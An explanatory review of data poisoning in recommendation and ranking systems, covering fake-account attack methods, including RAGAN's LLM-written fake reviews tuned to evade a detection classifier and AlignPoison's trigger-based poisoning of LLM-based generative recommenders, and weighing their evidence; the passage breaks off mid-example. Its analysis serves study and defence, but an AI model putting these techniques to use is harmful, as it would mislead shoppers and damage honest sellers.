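# Poisoned training data in ranking and recommendation systems: attacks, evidence and defences

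## How ranking models learn from behaviour and how outsiders can alter the record

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as products, songs, videos or news stories, for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. Its ranking model puts the candidates in order. Shops, streaming services and search engines build many of these models from records of what people clicked, bought, rated, returned and reviewed. Data poisoning means adding or changing such records so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's computers, because anyone who can open an account can leave records. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 30 published attacks in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*. They think this weakness is to some extent unavoidable, because good recommendations depend on data from a large and open pool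 of users.

### From a table of behaviour to a score

At its simplest, the data is a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is an opinion the user states outright, such as a star rating for a film. Implicit feedback is a trace, such as a purchase, a search or a page view, from which the system infers a preference. Most cells in a table of ratings are empty because each person rates only a small part of the catalogue.

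Matrix factorisation fills the gaps. It was the main ingredient of the entries with which Koren and colleagues won prizes in Netflix's public contest for better film recommendations. The method gives every user and every item a vector, which is a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them. An item's numbers measure how far it has certain hidden traits, and a user's numbers measure the taste for those traits. Some traits turn out to resemble things people have names for, such as comedy versus drama, and others resist interpretation. The predicted score of user u for item i is the product of the two vectors:

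r̂ᵤᵢ = qᵢ · pᵤ

Here qᵢ is the item vector, pᵤ is the user vector, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

Σ (rᵤᵢ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ (‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖²)

where the sum runs over the pairs with a known rating rᵤᵢ. The squared difference punishes wrong predictions. The term with λ punishes large numbers in the vectors, which keeps the model from memorising quirks of the ratings it has seen.

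A simple example with one number per vector shows how false ratings change predictions for genuine users. Assume that the user vectors are fixed, as they are at every other step of one common training procedure, that λ is 1, and that the penalty is counted once per item. The best value for an item is the sum of pᵤ × rᵤᵢ over everyone who rated it, divided by the sum of pᵤ² plus 1. Three genuine users with pᵤ = 1 rate a kettle 4, so the kettle's value is 12/4 = 3. Two accounts controlled by an attacker have imitated those users' ratings of other goods, so they also have pᵤ = 1. When they rate the kettle 1, its value falls to 14/6, about 2.3. The predicted score also falls for every genuine user of similar taste, including people who have never come across the kettle.

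Clicks and purchases need a different loss because they contain no dislikes. *iALS++* (2021) uses one that pulls the score of every observed user-item pair towards 1 and the scores of all pairs, observed or not, towards 0. Without the second pull, a model that predicted 1 for everything would fit the data perfectly. An attacker can't record a dislike, but the formula implies that a fake account can still lower an item's scores by interacting with other items its audience likes and not with the item itself, because the missing interaction counts as weak evidence against the item.

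### Clicks, position and the feedback loop

Product search draws on more than this table. Amazon's search engine once consisted of several hand-tuned ranking functions, and *Amazon Search* (Sorokina and Cantú-Paz, 2016) describes the machine-learned rankers that replaced them. In *Behavioral Feature Boosting via Substitute Relationships for E-commerce Search*, Dong, Momma and colleagues at Amazon (2026) describe a ranker made of boosted decision trees and trained on 3 million queries from one month. The ranker's inputs include behavioural features, which are computed from clicks, additions to the basket, purchases and ratings. One such feature is sales velocity, a count of recent orders that gives newer ones more weight.

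New products have no sales to count, so Dong and colleagues gave them a provisional figure averaged from the sales of close substitutes. In one search, a well-rated fountain pen with a sales velocity of 89 ranked sixth under a newly trained ranker that didn't use the provisional figure. The same pen ranked third under a ranker that did use it, with a provisional figure of 297. Because the figure depends on substitutes' sales, an order for one product, real or fake, can raise the rank of another.

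Clicks are imperfect evidence of what people want because people click on what they notice, which is mostly the top of the list. Researchers call this position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) models the chance of a click as the chance that the user examines that position, times the chance that the user clicks on the result after examining it. To correct for position bias, it divides each click by the examination probability. If users examine the top position 80% of the time and the tenth position 10% of the time, a click at the top counts as 1.25 clicks and a click in tenth place counts as 10.

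The correction assumes that clicks are sincere, so a false click far down the list gets the same tenfold weight as a real one. Joachims and colleagues found their method robust to noisy clicks and to errors in the assumed examination probabilities, but an attacker's clicks, unlike that noise, are aimed at a particular outcome.

Rankings also shape the next round of training data. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which users generate data, the data train a model, and the model decides what users see and can respond to next. Popular items collect more responses and grow more popular. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated this loop using Amazon purchase data. Individual users' purchases became more varied, while overall demand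 concentrated on a few popular items.

An attacker can exploit this feedback loop. If fake activity raises an item a few places, the item attracts genuine clicks, and those clicks train the next model. A demoted item loses the chance to gather the genuine clicks that would correct its record. Barlacchi and colleagues studied ordinary demand, so their results don't show how much the loop amplifies an attack.

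### Records that outsiders can write

Some of the records that outsiders create feed a trained model, some feed a fixed rule, and many feed both. A fixed rule is a threshold or sorting order that the platform's staff set in advance and that training does not change. Amazon states that it orders search results by predictions of the "best fit", which take into account how often customers bought and returned an item. According to its help page, *Searching and Browsing for Items*, shoppers can also sort results by recent sales or customer reviews. Amazon applies a fixed threshold to sellers as well. Its *Order defect rate* states that negative feedback, guarantee claims and credit-card chargebacks together must affect under 1% of a seller's orders over 60 days, and that a seller above that threshold may lose selling privileges.

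| Record | Usual destination | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Trained model | Adds a row to the user-item table |
| Click or view | Trained model | Training label, or input to a click-through rate |
| Order | Both | Sales feature in a ranker; best-seller sort; trigger for fraud penalties |
| Refund or return | Both | Measure of satisfaction after purchase; chargebacks count towards a seller's defect rate |
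| Star rating | Both | Entry in the user-item table; sort by average review |
| Review text | Trained model | Input to recommenders that learn from text |
| Complaint | Fixed rule | Counts towards a threshold for suspension |

The requirements of an attack depend on whether the false records feed a trained model or a fixed rule. To change a trained model, the records have to shift a statistical estimate that also draws on genuine data, and the attacker has to wait for the platform to retrain the model. A fixed rule takes effect at a set threshold, which a handful of complaints may be enough to reach for a small seller.

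Penalties for fraud are also rules of this kind, even where a learned detector picks out the suspects. Brushing means placing fake orders for one's own goods to raise their sales record and rank. The *Fake Transaction Policy* of Lazada, a South-East Asian marketplace, allows it to delete the orders and reviews involved, lower the seller's listings in search and issue up to 16 penalty points. In reverse brushing, an attacker places fake orders with a rival to get the rival penalised. Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence* describes a case in which the Chinese marketplace Taobao lowered a shop's search rank after a competitor had arranged the purchase of 1,500 items there. Sixth Tone also reports that Taobao's parent company, Alibaba, lowered the search rank of more than 22,000 stores for false transactions in one month.

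### The threat model

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In recommendation systems, the attacker usually wants to change the rank of a particular product, seller or piece of content, called the target item. A promotion attack is poisoning meant to raise the target item's rank, and a demotion attack is meant to lower it. Earlier researchers called these push and nuke attacks. Some attackers want to make a service's recommendations worse overall. Group demotion is an outcome in which the poisoned model ranks a whole class of sellers or content lower, including members that the attacker never touched.

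Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's task as two nested optimisations. Let D be the genuine data and D′ the false data:

choose D′ to maximise A(D, D′, Θ*), where Θ* minimises the training loss on D and D′ together

A measures how well the attack succeeds, and Θ* stands for the parameters that the platform's training would produce. The attacker trains a model on the genuine and false data, checks how far the target item has moved, adjusts the false data and repeats. Outsiders seldom have the platform's model, so they run this procedure on a surrogate, a model they train locally to stand in for it. How well the attack works on the real system depends on how similar the two models are.

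Nguyen and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the prediction function, its parameters and the full history of interactions, a grey-box attacker has limited knowledge, and a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the users' past behaviour. Other authors use "black-box" more loosely, so the label alone gives little information about how much the attacker had to know. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes its attack as black-box, yet the attacker holds part of the training data, or public data from a closely related domain. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), the attacker likewise doesn't know the model but has a share of its training data. This assumption has some basis, since some companies have published parts of their datasets.

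An attack's budget is counted in fake accounts, which the attacker controls and whose recorded behaviour enters the training data. Older papers call that record a shilling profile. Attackers limit both the number of accounts and the number of items each account touches, because genuine users interact with only a few items and a busy new account stands out. The poisoning ratio expresses fake accounts as a share of the user base. Studies differ on whom they count in that base, so two ratios are comparable only when the denominators match. A low ratio does not prove that an attack would get past a platform's security staff. *IndirectAD* acknowledges this limit, since it measured what the false data do to a model under a small budget and did not attempt a full deployment against every anti-abuse mechanism.

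Platforms can also make the opposite error, a false positive, in which a detector marks a genuine account, review or sale as fake. One persistent cause, according to Nguyen and colleagues, is that tastes shift with seasons and trends, and real users whose behaviour changes can look like impostors.

Researchers often measure an attack's success by hit ratio or exposure. The hit ratio is the share of genuine users whose list of N recommendations contains the target item. Exposure is the share of user attention that an item or group receives, which researchers usually compute from its positions in the rankings shown.

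False records change a model's parameters only when the platform trains on them. Freno, Saveski and colleagues, who worked on recommendations from purchase logs, note that platforms must retrain regularly on fresh data because customer preferences drift. Retraining gives attackers regular openings, but it also lets old false records drop out. In the system of Dong and colleagues, the ranker learns from a month of searches, while the borrowed sales figure refreshes at short intervals, every four hours in their example. A false order can therefore change a product's inputs within hours, but it can change the model itself only at the next training run. Strictly speaking, only the change to the model is poisoning. Evidence from real marketplaces rarely separates the two, because outside observers see only that the rank moved.

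### Neighbouring kinds of manipulation

Changing content that a system reads only at query time is a different attack from poisoning its training data. A seller who rewrites a product listing to suit the ranker changes the input to a trained model but not its parameters, so the effect ends when the listing is corrected. Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish profile pollution, in which the attacker tampers with the histories of genuine users, usually through a security hole in the website, and which is harder to carry out on a large scale. Wang and colleagues treat model poisoning as a separate attack, in which the attacker sends corrupted updates to the model instead of false behaviour. It matters where users' own devices do part of the training.

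Bribing an employee to restore a banned seller or delete a bad review is not poisoning, because the employee uses legitimate access and no one has to fake any behaviour. Internal controls are the remedy, and statistical methods help little. A platform that favours its own goods is not poisoning its data either, because it sets the ranking itself. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021) found Amazon doing this.

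### Two measures of disadvantage to groups

Harm to a group can fall on the people who sell or on the people who browse, and each side needs its own measure.

For sellers the measure is exposure relative to merit. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) starts from the principle that an item should receive exposure in proportion to its merit, meaning its relevance to what the user wants, and averages both quantities over a group's members. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) gives the comparison between groups G₀ and G₁ as a ratio of ratios:

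(Exposure(G₀) / Relevance(G₀)) ÷ (Exposure(G₁) / Relevance(G₁))

A value of 1 means both groups receive the same attention per unit of merit, and a value below 1 means G₀ receives less. Platforms infer relevance from behaviour, so poisoning the record with false behaviour can lower a group's inferred relevance along with its exposure. The ratio may then stay near 1 while the group loses most of its audience. A fair test needs an estimate of merit that the false records have not affected, such as one from clean data or human judges.

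For users, the measure is the quality gap, which is the difference in recommendation quality between two groups, for example in the share of people who see something they want. Such gaps arise even without an attacker. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) contains simulations in which the ordinary feedback loop harmed some users more than others. To attribute a gap to poisoning, a researcher has to compare it with the gap under clean data.

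A small example shows that the measures can change independently. A shop shows one product each to 100 campers who want a tent and 100 cooks who want a kettle. Northern and southern sellers offer equally good tents and kettles. With clean data, everyone sees the right kind of product, and half of each group sees a northern one and half a southern one. In one attack, false records push southern goods down the ranking, so only 10 campers and 10 cooks still see them. In another, false records distort the model's predictions for cooks, so half of them see a tent, while views remain evenly split between north and south.

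| Situation | Views, north | Views, south | South's exposure per merit ÷ north's | Campers who see what they want | Cooks who see what they want | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Southern sellers demoted | 180 | 20 | 0.11 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Cooks' tastes confused | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Southern sellers could be ruined without any shopper noticing. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that a system can score well on group exposure measures by showing a group's items to people who have no use for those items, as the confused cooks illustrate.

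### Borderline cases

A training formula gives the same result for the same numbers whatever the motive behind them, so distinguishing manipulation from honest use requires a separate test. A workable one is whether someone who took the record at face value would be misled about who acted or what they did.

A seller who buys his own goods makes the sales count misleading. People take each order to mean that a customer wanted the product, and here none did, even if money changed hands and a parcel arrived. In practice the parcel is often empty. KrASIA's *How to stay honest or not as an e-commerce merchant in China* describes merchants who recruit friends, relatives and professional brushers to place orders, then fake the dispatch and receive glowing reviews in return. A friend's order is genuine if she wants the product and pays for it herself.

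Fans who agree to play a song in the same week are harder to classify. Researchers have simulated a similar case, in which fans coordinate their playlists. If each fan uses one account and does listen, every record is true. The model may wrongly treat the plays as independent signs of taste, but the fans haven't claimed that they are. The records would be false if fans used extra accounts or left the song playing on muted phones. A platform can give coordinated listening less weight without accusing anyone of fraud. Koren and colleagues mention both heavy advertising and adversarial users as reasons to give some observations less weight in training.

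An honest boycott also leaves a true record, because people did stop buying and the fall in rank reflects a real fall in demand. Ratings are more complicated. A past customer who gives one star over a company's labour practices is sincere, but a model will treat the rating as a judgment of the product. Someone who never owned the product but claims it broke is lying, even if the cause is good. A protester who openly writes that she has not bought it is being honest, but her one-star rating lowers the average as much as an owner's would.

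## Simulated attacks on single items

Researchers usually test poisoning attacks on old data, where they can't mislead real users. They train a recommender on a public dataset of ratings, purchases or plays and measure the target item's hit ratio, which is the share of users who have the item in their recommendations. Then they add fake accounts with false histories, retrain the recommender and measure the hit ratio again. They take the change in hit ratio as the effect of the attack.

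Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, followed this design with MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They chose ten target films at random and trained the recommender 30 times for each measurement because its output was unstable. Before the attack, a target film appeared among the ten recommendations of 0.25% of users, or about two people. They then added 47 fake accounts, equal to 5% of the number of genuine users. This raised the figure to 1.51%, or about 14 people, which is a sixfold increase but amounts to about a dozen more people.

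### Hand-made profiles

In the 2000s, researchers used simple recipes to generate fake accounts' ratings. Each account gives the target item the top rating and rates some other items, called fillers, so that it looks like an ordinary user and shares rated items with genuine users. A random attack picks the fillers at random and draws their ratings from the distribution of all ratings on the site. An average attack draws each filler's rating from around that item's mean, which the attacker has to know. A bandwagon attack includes some very popular items, because many genuine users have rated them. According to *IndirectAD*, Lam and Riedl systematically studied random and average attacks in 2004, covering both recommenders that compare users and recommenders that compare items.

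These recipes are designed without regard to the model under attack, and they are weak but do have some effect. At a 5% ratio on MovieLens-100K, Huang and colleagues measured hit ratios of 0.78% for the random attack and 0.81% for the bandwagon attack, about half the hit ratio of their own optimised attack. On data from the music site Last.fm, the random attack (2.16%) did better than the bandwagon attack (1.76%) and came close to the optimised one (2.43%).

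### Choosing false records by optimisation

Later researchers let the model determine the false records. Li and colleagues did this for matrix factorisation in 2016, with a method called projected gradient ascent, or PGA. The attacker's task is the nested problem introduced earlier, now with the hit ratio as the measure of success and with explicit limits on each account:

choose the fake accounts' ratings to maximise HR(t, Θ*)

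subject to:
- each fake account rates the target t and at most n fillers
- every rating is a whole number that the site allows
- Θ* minimises the training loss on genuine and false ratings together

Here HR(t, Θ*) is the target's hit ratio under the trained parameters Θ*. The problem can't be solved exactly for any realistic dataset. Ratings come in whole stars, so the attacker can't change one slightly to see whether that helps. The hit ratio also changes in steps, only when the target enters or leaves a user's recommendation list. And the attacker has to train a new model to test each candidate set of ratings.

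*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) dealt with the first two difficulties by smoothing the problem. It allowed fractional ratings during the calculation and replaced the hit ratio with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the target's predicted score approaches and passes those of the items already in a user's list. A smooth penalty has a gradient, which shows how much the penalty would change if each rating changed a little. The attacker uses the gradient to adjust the ratings in the direction that reduces the penalty.

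Retraining is harder to avoid, and the answer depends on the type of recommender. Fang had worked with Yang, Gong and Liu in 2018 on recommenders that treat users and items as points in a network, joined by a line wherever a user has rated an item. Such a system imagines a walker who starts at user u, follows lines in proportion to the ratings on them, and returns to u with probability α at each step. The shares of time that the walker spends at each point form a vector p that satisfies

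p = (1 − α) Q p + α e

where Q holds the chances of moving from one point to another and e marks the starting user. The system recommends the unrated items where the walker spends most time. A fake account adds new lines, and since the equation is explicit, an attacker can calculate their effect. When Fang and colleagues re-ran the 2018 attack on reviews from Yelp, 0.5% fake accounts raised the average target's hit ratio from 0.23% to 13.6%.

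For matrix factorisation they used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one record disappeared, without training the model again. The estimate is

change in prediction ≈ (1/E) · ∇r̂ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

where E is the number of ratings, ∇r̂ measures how sensitive the prediction is to the model's parameters, and ∇ℓ measures how hard the record in question pulls on those parameters. H describes how steeply the training loss curves, and so how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. The attack adds up these effects to find the 400 genuine users whose records matter most to the target item, then optimises the false ratings with only those users in view.

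For the false ratings themselves, they derived the slope of an item's vector with respect to one fake rating:

slope = (λI + Σ xᵤxᵤᵀ + zzᵀ)⁻¹ z

The sum runs over the genuine users who rated the item, z is the fake account's vector, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. When each vector has only one number, the calculation is ordinary division. In the earlier kettle example, with three genuine raters and two fake ones, each star that a fake account adds or removes moves the kettle's value by 1/6. If 300 genuine users had rated the kettle instead of three, the same star would move it by 1/303.

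In its last step, the attack keeps the 20 items with the largest fractional ratings as fillers, but replaces those ratings with ordinary-looking ones drawn around each item's genuine mean. On the Yelp data, which has 11,534 users, adding fake accounts equal to 0.5% of the number of genuine users raised the average target's hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6%. PGA reached 16.2% with the same number of accounts. At 5%, the two attacks reached 68.1% and 64.4%, so the attack improves little on PGA once the attacker has plenty of accounts. Selecting influential users did not always help either, as a version that considered every user did marginally better at 0.5% on Yelp.

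There is no such formula for neural networks, because a change to one rating can affect every parameter. Huang and colleagues therefore used a surrogate model in a different way. They add one fake account that has rated only the target, train the surrogate normally, and then continue training with an extra term that pushes the target up genuine users' lists. The result approximates a recommender that an attack has already corrupted. They use this model's top predictions for the fake account as its fillers. Each time an item is used as a filler, its chance of being chosen again falls, so the target becomes linked to a wide range of items. They then repeat the process for the next account.

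In their experiments, most of the promotion came from the simplest part of the fake profile, the rating for the target itself. When the fake accounts no longer rated the target by default, the optimised attack's hit ratio at 5% on MovieLens-100K fell from 1.51% to 0.64%, and the random, bandwagon and PGA attacks had no effect.

### Linking the target to an easier item

A direct attack has to persuade the model that users want an item far from their tastes. *IndirectAD* takes a detour through a trigger item, one that the same users could more easily be led to like. The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the data. For each candidate trigger, the attacker runs a single round of optimisation and notes how far the loss falls, and the candidate with the largest fall becomes the trigger. The fake accounts then interact with both the trigger and the target, so that the model learns to place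 the two close together. Their remaining records minimise

α × loss for the target + (1 − α) × loss for the trigger

with α set at 0.5. Values from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. The choice of trigger mattered more. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, a trigger picked for its current standing with the intended users gave a hit ratio of 0.53%, and one picked for how easily it could be promoted gave 1.14%.

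Those figures come from the setting most favourable to the attacker, where the attack targets a cluster of users with similar tastes and the hit ratio is measured within that cluster, in lists of 20. The attack was designed against weighted matrix factorisation, a model for clicks and purchases, and tested on it and two neural networks. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, the target's hit ratio on the book data rose from zero to 1.14% with matrix factorisation and to 0.76% with each of the networks. At a poisoning ratio of 0.05%, the hit ratio was 0.38% with matrix factorisation and 0.10% and 0.48% with the two networks. An earlier injection attack by Tang, Wen and Wang (2020) produced a hit ratio of zero in five of these six tests and 0.10% in the other. When users were chosen at random instead of by taste, the 0.05% attack on matrix factorisation produced a hit ratio of only 0.01%.

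In absolute terms, the attack had a small effect. It put the target book in a few people's top 20 and left it near the bottom for almost everyone else. The six main results on the book data are whole multiples of 1/1,050, which would fit a test of 1,050 cases. If so, under matrix factorisation the target appeared 12 times at the higher ratio and four times at the lower. In a further test on the same data, the target's average position after the attack was still around 20,300 out of 20,679 books.

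Some of the comparisons are also less stable than the main results suggest. In what appears to be the same random-user setting at 0.1%, the older attack scores zero in one experiment and 0.31% in another, while IndirectAD scores 0.40% and 0.74%. At 0.05%, the two attacks score 0.15% and 0.19% in the second experiment, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of IndirectAD's result. On MovieLens-1M, where 0.05% meant a single fake account, the hit ratio under matrix factorisation rose by 0.38 points, less than the 0.47-point difference between the two runs without any attack. The evidence for an effect is reasonably good at 0.1% on the shopping and games data, but patchy at 0.05%.

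### Fake accounts that write reviews

Recommenders increasingly learn from the text of reviews, which gives an attacker another input. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* describes an attack called RAGAN, in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes a review to go with each fake rating. The prompt includes pictures and descriptions of the product and a few genuine reviews as examples, and it asks for a particular style, such as that of a buyer who cares about price. Two other models steer the process. One is a surrogate recommender that reads reviews, and the other is a classifier that tries to tell fake accounts from genuine ones. The attacker minimises

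λ × (gap between the target's score and the scores of listed items) + (1 − λ) × (how well the classifier spots the fakes)

The attack did best against recommenders that read text. In a dataset of Amazon musical instrument reviews with 1,429 users, about seven attack accounts (0.5% of users) raised the target's hit ratio from zero to 33.2% in DeepCoNN, a neural recommender built on reviews. An older attack that generated its reviews with GPT-2, a much weaker language model, reached 12.2%. The gap was smaller on Yelp, where the newer attack reached 8.4% and the older one 5.5%.

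RAGAN also outperformed ten earlier attacks when the recommender used only ratings. At a ratio of 3% on the instrument data, it put the target in 63.1% of lists under weighted matrix factorisation, compared with 55.3% for the GPT-2 attack and 26.5% for the old random attack. The paper attributes this to RAGAN's better reviews, but these recommenders don't use the text, so the reviews can have helped only by guiding the attacker towards better ratings. The hit ratio doesn't measure how persuasive the reviews are to people.

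### Recommenders that generate their answers

Generative recommenders, a newer design, give every item a code made of a few tokens, much as a language model breaks text into pieces. They then use the user's history to predict the next item's code one token at a time. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked such recommenders built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model.

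In one simulated conditional attack, the attacker picks a popular trigger item and an obscure target item, then injects user histories that end with the trigger followed by the target. After retraining, the model should recommend the target to a user who has just looked at the trigger. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target a metal clamp. For a user who had viewed cutting oil, an angle gauge and then the caliper, the clean model left the clamp out of its top 50, while the poisoned model ranked it first.

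The attacker needs no training data, only the catalogue and the ability to ask the recommender for suggestions. AlignPoison uses those queries to choose the one or two items that precede the trigger in each false history. A good prefix Q contains items that the recommender suggests often, and the clean model already ranks the trigger highly after it. The score multiplies the two signals:

U(Q) = (score for the trigger's rank after Q)ᵃ × (how often Q's items appear in suggestions)ᵇ

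The exponents a and b set the weight of each signal. The attacker then picks prefixes with probability proportional to exp(U(Q)/τ). A small τ concentrates the false histories on the prefixes with the highest U(Q), and a large τ spreads them more evenly. On short-video data, 100 queries were enough for nearly the full effect.

Zhang and colleagues report the rise in the target's hit ratio over the clean model, in percentage points, for lists of ten:

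| Dataset | False histories | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial goods | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial goods | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

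Much of the effect comes from placing the trigger directly before the target. Choosing the prefixes carefully adds almost nothing on office products at 1%, but it adds a good deal elsewhere, especially when there are few false histories.

These gains are not directly comparable with IndirectAD's much smaller ones, because every test history ends with the trigger. They apply only to people who have just looked at that item. If 1% of visits included such a moment, a gain of 36.7 points at that moment would add about 0.37 points to the target's hit ratio across all visits. That may still suit a seller, since people who have just looked at a caliper are the most likely to need a related tool.

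### What the ratios mean on a service with a million users

On a service with a million users, a ratio of 0.05% is 500 fake accounts, 0.1% is 1,000, 1% is 10,000 and 5% is 50,000. AlignPoison's ratio is the share of histories in the poisoned dataset that are false. With a million genuine histories, an attacker would need about 5,000 false ones for a ratio of 0.5% and 10,100 for 1%. The attacker would need the same number of accounts only if each account supplied one history.

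No experiment described here came near that scale. The table gives the number of accounts each one used and the average number of genuine records per item, calculated from the size of each dataset. The trigger-item hit ratios refer to the half of the users that the attacker could see, and use lists of 20 instead of ten.

| Attack and dataset | Genuine users | Fake accounts | Genuine records per item | Hit ratio before and after |
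|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, Yelp | 11,534 | 58 (0.5%) | 20 | 0.15% → 22.6% |
| Influence function, Amazon music | 8,844 | 44 (0.5%) | 6 | 0.17% → 15.2% |
| Deep learning, MovieLens-100K | 943 | 47 (5%) | 59 | 0.25% → 1.5% |
| Deep learning, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 302 (5%) | 270 | 0.17% → 1.0% |
| Trigger item, Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 0% → 1.1% |
| Trigger item, MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3 (0.1%) | 233 | 5.4% → 6.5% |
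| Generated reviews, Amazon instruments | 1,429 | 43 (3%) | 11 | 0% → 56.2% |

The number of fake accounts relative to the number of ratings an item already has predicts an attack's result better than the poisoning ratio does. An attack at 0.5% on Yelp achieved far more than one at 5% on MovieLens-100K. The 58 fake accounts on Yelp gave the target about three times as many ratings as an average business had, while the 47 on MovieLens-100K supplied fewer ratings than an average film already had. The slope formula supports this, since in matrix factorisation the effect of a fake rating depends on how many people have rated that item, not on how many people use the service.

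The comparison is rough, because the studies attacked different models by different methods, and the seven review-writing accounts had more effect than their number would suggest. Still, it suggests that the conversion to a million users could be too high or too low. A few dozen accounts might be enough for a new product with ten genuine sales, and 500 might do nothing for one with 100,000.

### Demotion

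All five of these studies measured promotion. Huang and colleagues set demotion aside, arguing that an attacker can demote an item by promoting others. They cite work from 2017 for this but do not test it. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* gives the same reason, citing Huang and colleagues, and does not test it either.

The claim is correct in the sense that a list of ten has only ten places, so any item that enters pushes another out. But removing a particular rival can require promoting many items. If the rival's product is tenth in a user's list, one promoted item that overtakes it is enough to remove it. If it is first, the attacker has to lift ten other items above it, and the right ten may differ from user to user. A single promoted item would only move it to second place, where it would get somewhat less attention but keep the same hit ratio.

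The published gains put a limit on what this method could do. If the other items stay in the same order, a promoted item that enters an extra 1.1% of lists can remove a rival from at most 1.1% of lists, and only if the rival was last in all of them. A rival that appeared in 20% of lists would still appear in at least 18.9%. The influence-function attack on Yelp could in principle displace items from about 22% of lists, but it would remove whichever item was tenth in each list.

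An attacker can also try to demote a rival item directly. *IndirectAD* lists two hand-made profiles that Mobasher and colleagues designed for this purpose in 2007. In a love/hate attack, fake accounts give the lowest rating to the target and the highest to everything else. In a reverse bandwagon attack, they give low ratings to both the target and items that are already widely disliked, so that the model groups them together.

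Demoting an item is usually harder than promoting one, because a rival worth attacking is probably popular, whereas the items people want to promote tend to be obscure and have few genuine ratings to outweigh. In the kettle example, two one-star ratings lowered the item's value from 3 to 2.3. With 300 genuine raters instead of three, the same two ratings would lower it from 3.99 to 3.97.

In some systems, a low rating from a fake account would help the item it was meant to harm. Huang and colleagues converted every rating into a record that the user had rated the film, as designers of click-based recommenders often do. A one-star rating then counts the same as any other interaction, so an attacker who wants to demote a film has to use fake interactions with other films.

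Success at promoting items is weak evidence about demoting them. Promoting one item into a fixed-length list pushes another out, but promotion and demotion attacks involve different targets, different amounts of genuine data to overcome and sometimes different kinds of record.

### How far the simulations carry over

The datasets are small and old, which probably exaggerates the effects. MovieLens-1M contains ratings by people who joined a film site in 2000, and Zhang and colleagues used Amazon reviews mostly from 2016 to 2018. Researchers also tend to drop users and products with very few records. This excludes new products, whose rank a few false records could most easily change.

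The attacker's knowledge varies more than the results do. The main results of Fang and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the ratings and the model's settings. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker just 30% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio fell only from 0.99% to 0.92%. Those ratings came from the same site, however, and *IndirectAD* warns that data from an unrelated platform, which it did not test, might work less well.

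The headline figures don't account for platform defences, which matter a great deal at small budgets. When Fang and colleagues removed the accounts that a simple classifier flagged, the result on Yelp at a 0.5% budget dropped from 22.6% to 4.7%. The simulations also leave out the cost of buying goods to create a purchase record and the work of keeping hundreds of accounts looking genuine for months.

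However, the experiments may also understate an attack's effect. They stop after a single round of retraining, so they miss the feedback loop described earlier, through which a promoted item that people liked could keep rising without further help from the attacker.

Later studies that re-ran earlier attacks got widely different results, so a single result is weak evidence of how well an attack works. At a ratio of 5%, PGA reached hit ratios of 57% on Amazon music and 64% on Yelp in tests by Fang and colleagues, but 0.9% on MovieLens-100K and 2.1% on Last.fm in tests by Huang and colleagues. In the RAGAN experiments, at a ratio of 3%, its hit ratio ranged from 2.5% to 39% depending on the dataset and the recommender.

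The reported lead of new attacks over older ones varies just as much. Huang and colleagues' attack reached 6.2 times the hit ratio of PGA for unpopular films on MovieLens-100K at 5%. When the RAGAN study compared the same two attacks on nine combinations of dataset and model, the lead ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 times. Even these comparisons may overstate the newest method's lead, because researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune the old ones carefully. A recurring result is that a few dozen false histories can lift an obscure item in a small dataset, with or without an elaborate method for choosing them.

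## Simulated attacks on groups of sellers, users or content

### An illustration with new sellers

If a ranking model learns something about sellers as a group, false records about a few of them can lower the rank of the rest. A hypothetical marketplace has fifty established sellers and fifty new ones. Each group has had 10,000 visits and 500 purchases, so 5% of visits to each group end in a purchase. An attacker then adds 2,000 false records of visits without a purchase, spread over five of the new sellers.

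The marketplace ranks sellers by logistic regression, a model that predicts the chance of a purchase from a weighted sum of features. One feature records whether the seller is new:

log-odds of a purchase = a + b × (1 if the seller is new, 0 if not)

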